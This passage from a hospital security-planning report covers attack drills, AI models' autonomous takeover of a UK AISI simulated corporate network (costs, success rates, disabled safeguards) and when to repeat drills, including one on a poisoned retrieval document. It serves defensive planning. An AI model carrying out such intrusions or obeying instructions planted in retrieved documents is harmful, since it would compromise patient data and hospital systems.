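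The hospital's matrix needs a new column for outside chat and technical support tools, which the hospital, the supplier and the key broker's operator presumably all use. If an administrator once pasted a recovery key into a chat, anyone who can read the chat has the key. A sixth drill could give testers a copy of one such tool's contents and test the prediction that they will find no keys, passwords or patient records.

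### The falling cost of reaching a lower layer

The first two drills assume that an attacker already has an administrator's powers, which is becoming more realistic. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. In April, the first model to finish an easier, weakly defended network had done so in only 3 of 10 attempts, AISI found.

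*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research divisions, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. Each model started with a network connection but no account, and had to recover the password hash of the research division's built-in administrator. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

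GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. By the same calculation as for a clean record, 12 successes out of 12 imply a success rate of at least 78% under the test's conditions. Several of those conditions helped the models:

- AISI had disabled their safeguards against hacking.
- Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to an attack.
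- Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they didn't have to break into the outer servers first.

The network was also small and had no cloud login service, unlike most real ones. But AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Supporting software made a large difference in a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only one of the 18 models finished breaking into a live network until a cheap addition to the software let the others catch up.

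Models still fail against some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware, where it solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the top category, "Elite". The Zero Energy result doesn't show that a model can break a confidential VM either, because the goal was to get a Windows administrator's password hash.

It does change the likely price of the attacker's first step. RAND's lowest security level assumes an amateur with up to $1,000, enough for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra if the amateur could get it without safeguards. The amateur would more likely use a downloadable model, because its maker can't enforce safeguards on other people's computers. In 2025, downloadable models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in hacking ability. A later AISI comparison found a smaller gap, but it doesn't predict whether downloadable models will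 match the most recent jumps in ability.

Real attacks already combine such models with ready-made hacking software. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers worked faster and more cheaply, but exploited no new kinds of weakness. The hospital should therefore plan for somebody taking over the host's software or a cluster account during the contract, and judge the design mainly by which protections would still hold.

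### When to repeat a drill

| Change | Drills to repeat | What may have gone wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware of the processor, GPU or management controller | Host administrator and stolen attestation key | The update may have reset a protective setting, or a verifier may still accept the old version |
| GPU driver or other software in the guest image | Host administrator and cluster administrator | The driver may leave different data readable in the staging buffer |
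| Key-release or container policy | Cluster administrator, stolen attestation key and verifier outage | A looser rule may admit a machine or command that the old one refused |
| Model, prompt template or rules for the agent's tools | Poisoned retrieval document | The model may follow instructions that the old one ignored, or the rules may miss a new tool |

The provider should make each change at one site first, so that a failed drill leaves the other site on the old version. The supplier issues a new guest image every month, which is too often for a full set of manual drills. Before each approval, scripts can check that the broker still refuses altered images, unlisted processors and debug mode. People can run the longer attacks every quarter. AI agents may make these longer attacks cheaper. Thirty runs at $168 each would cost about $5,000, plus the work of containing the agents.

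All five drills should take place at least once a year, even if the service hasn't changed, because staff leave and attacks improve. A newly published attack on a component is a reason to test sooner. For example, Mior changed the expected result of the host drill on unpatched AMD servers.
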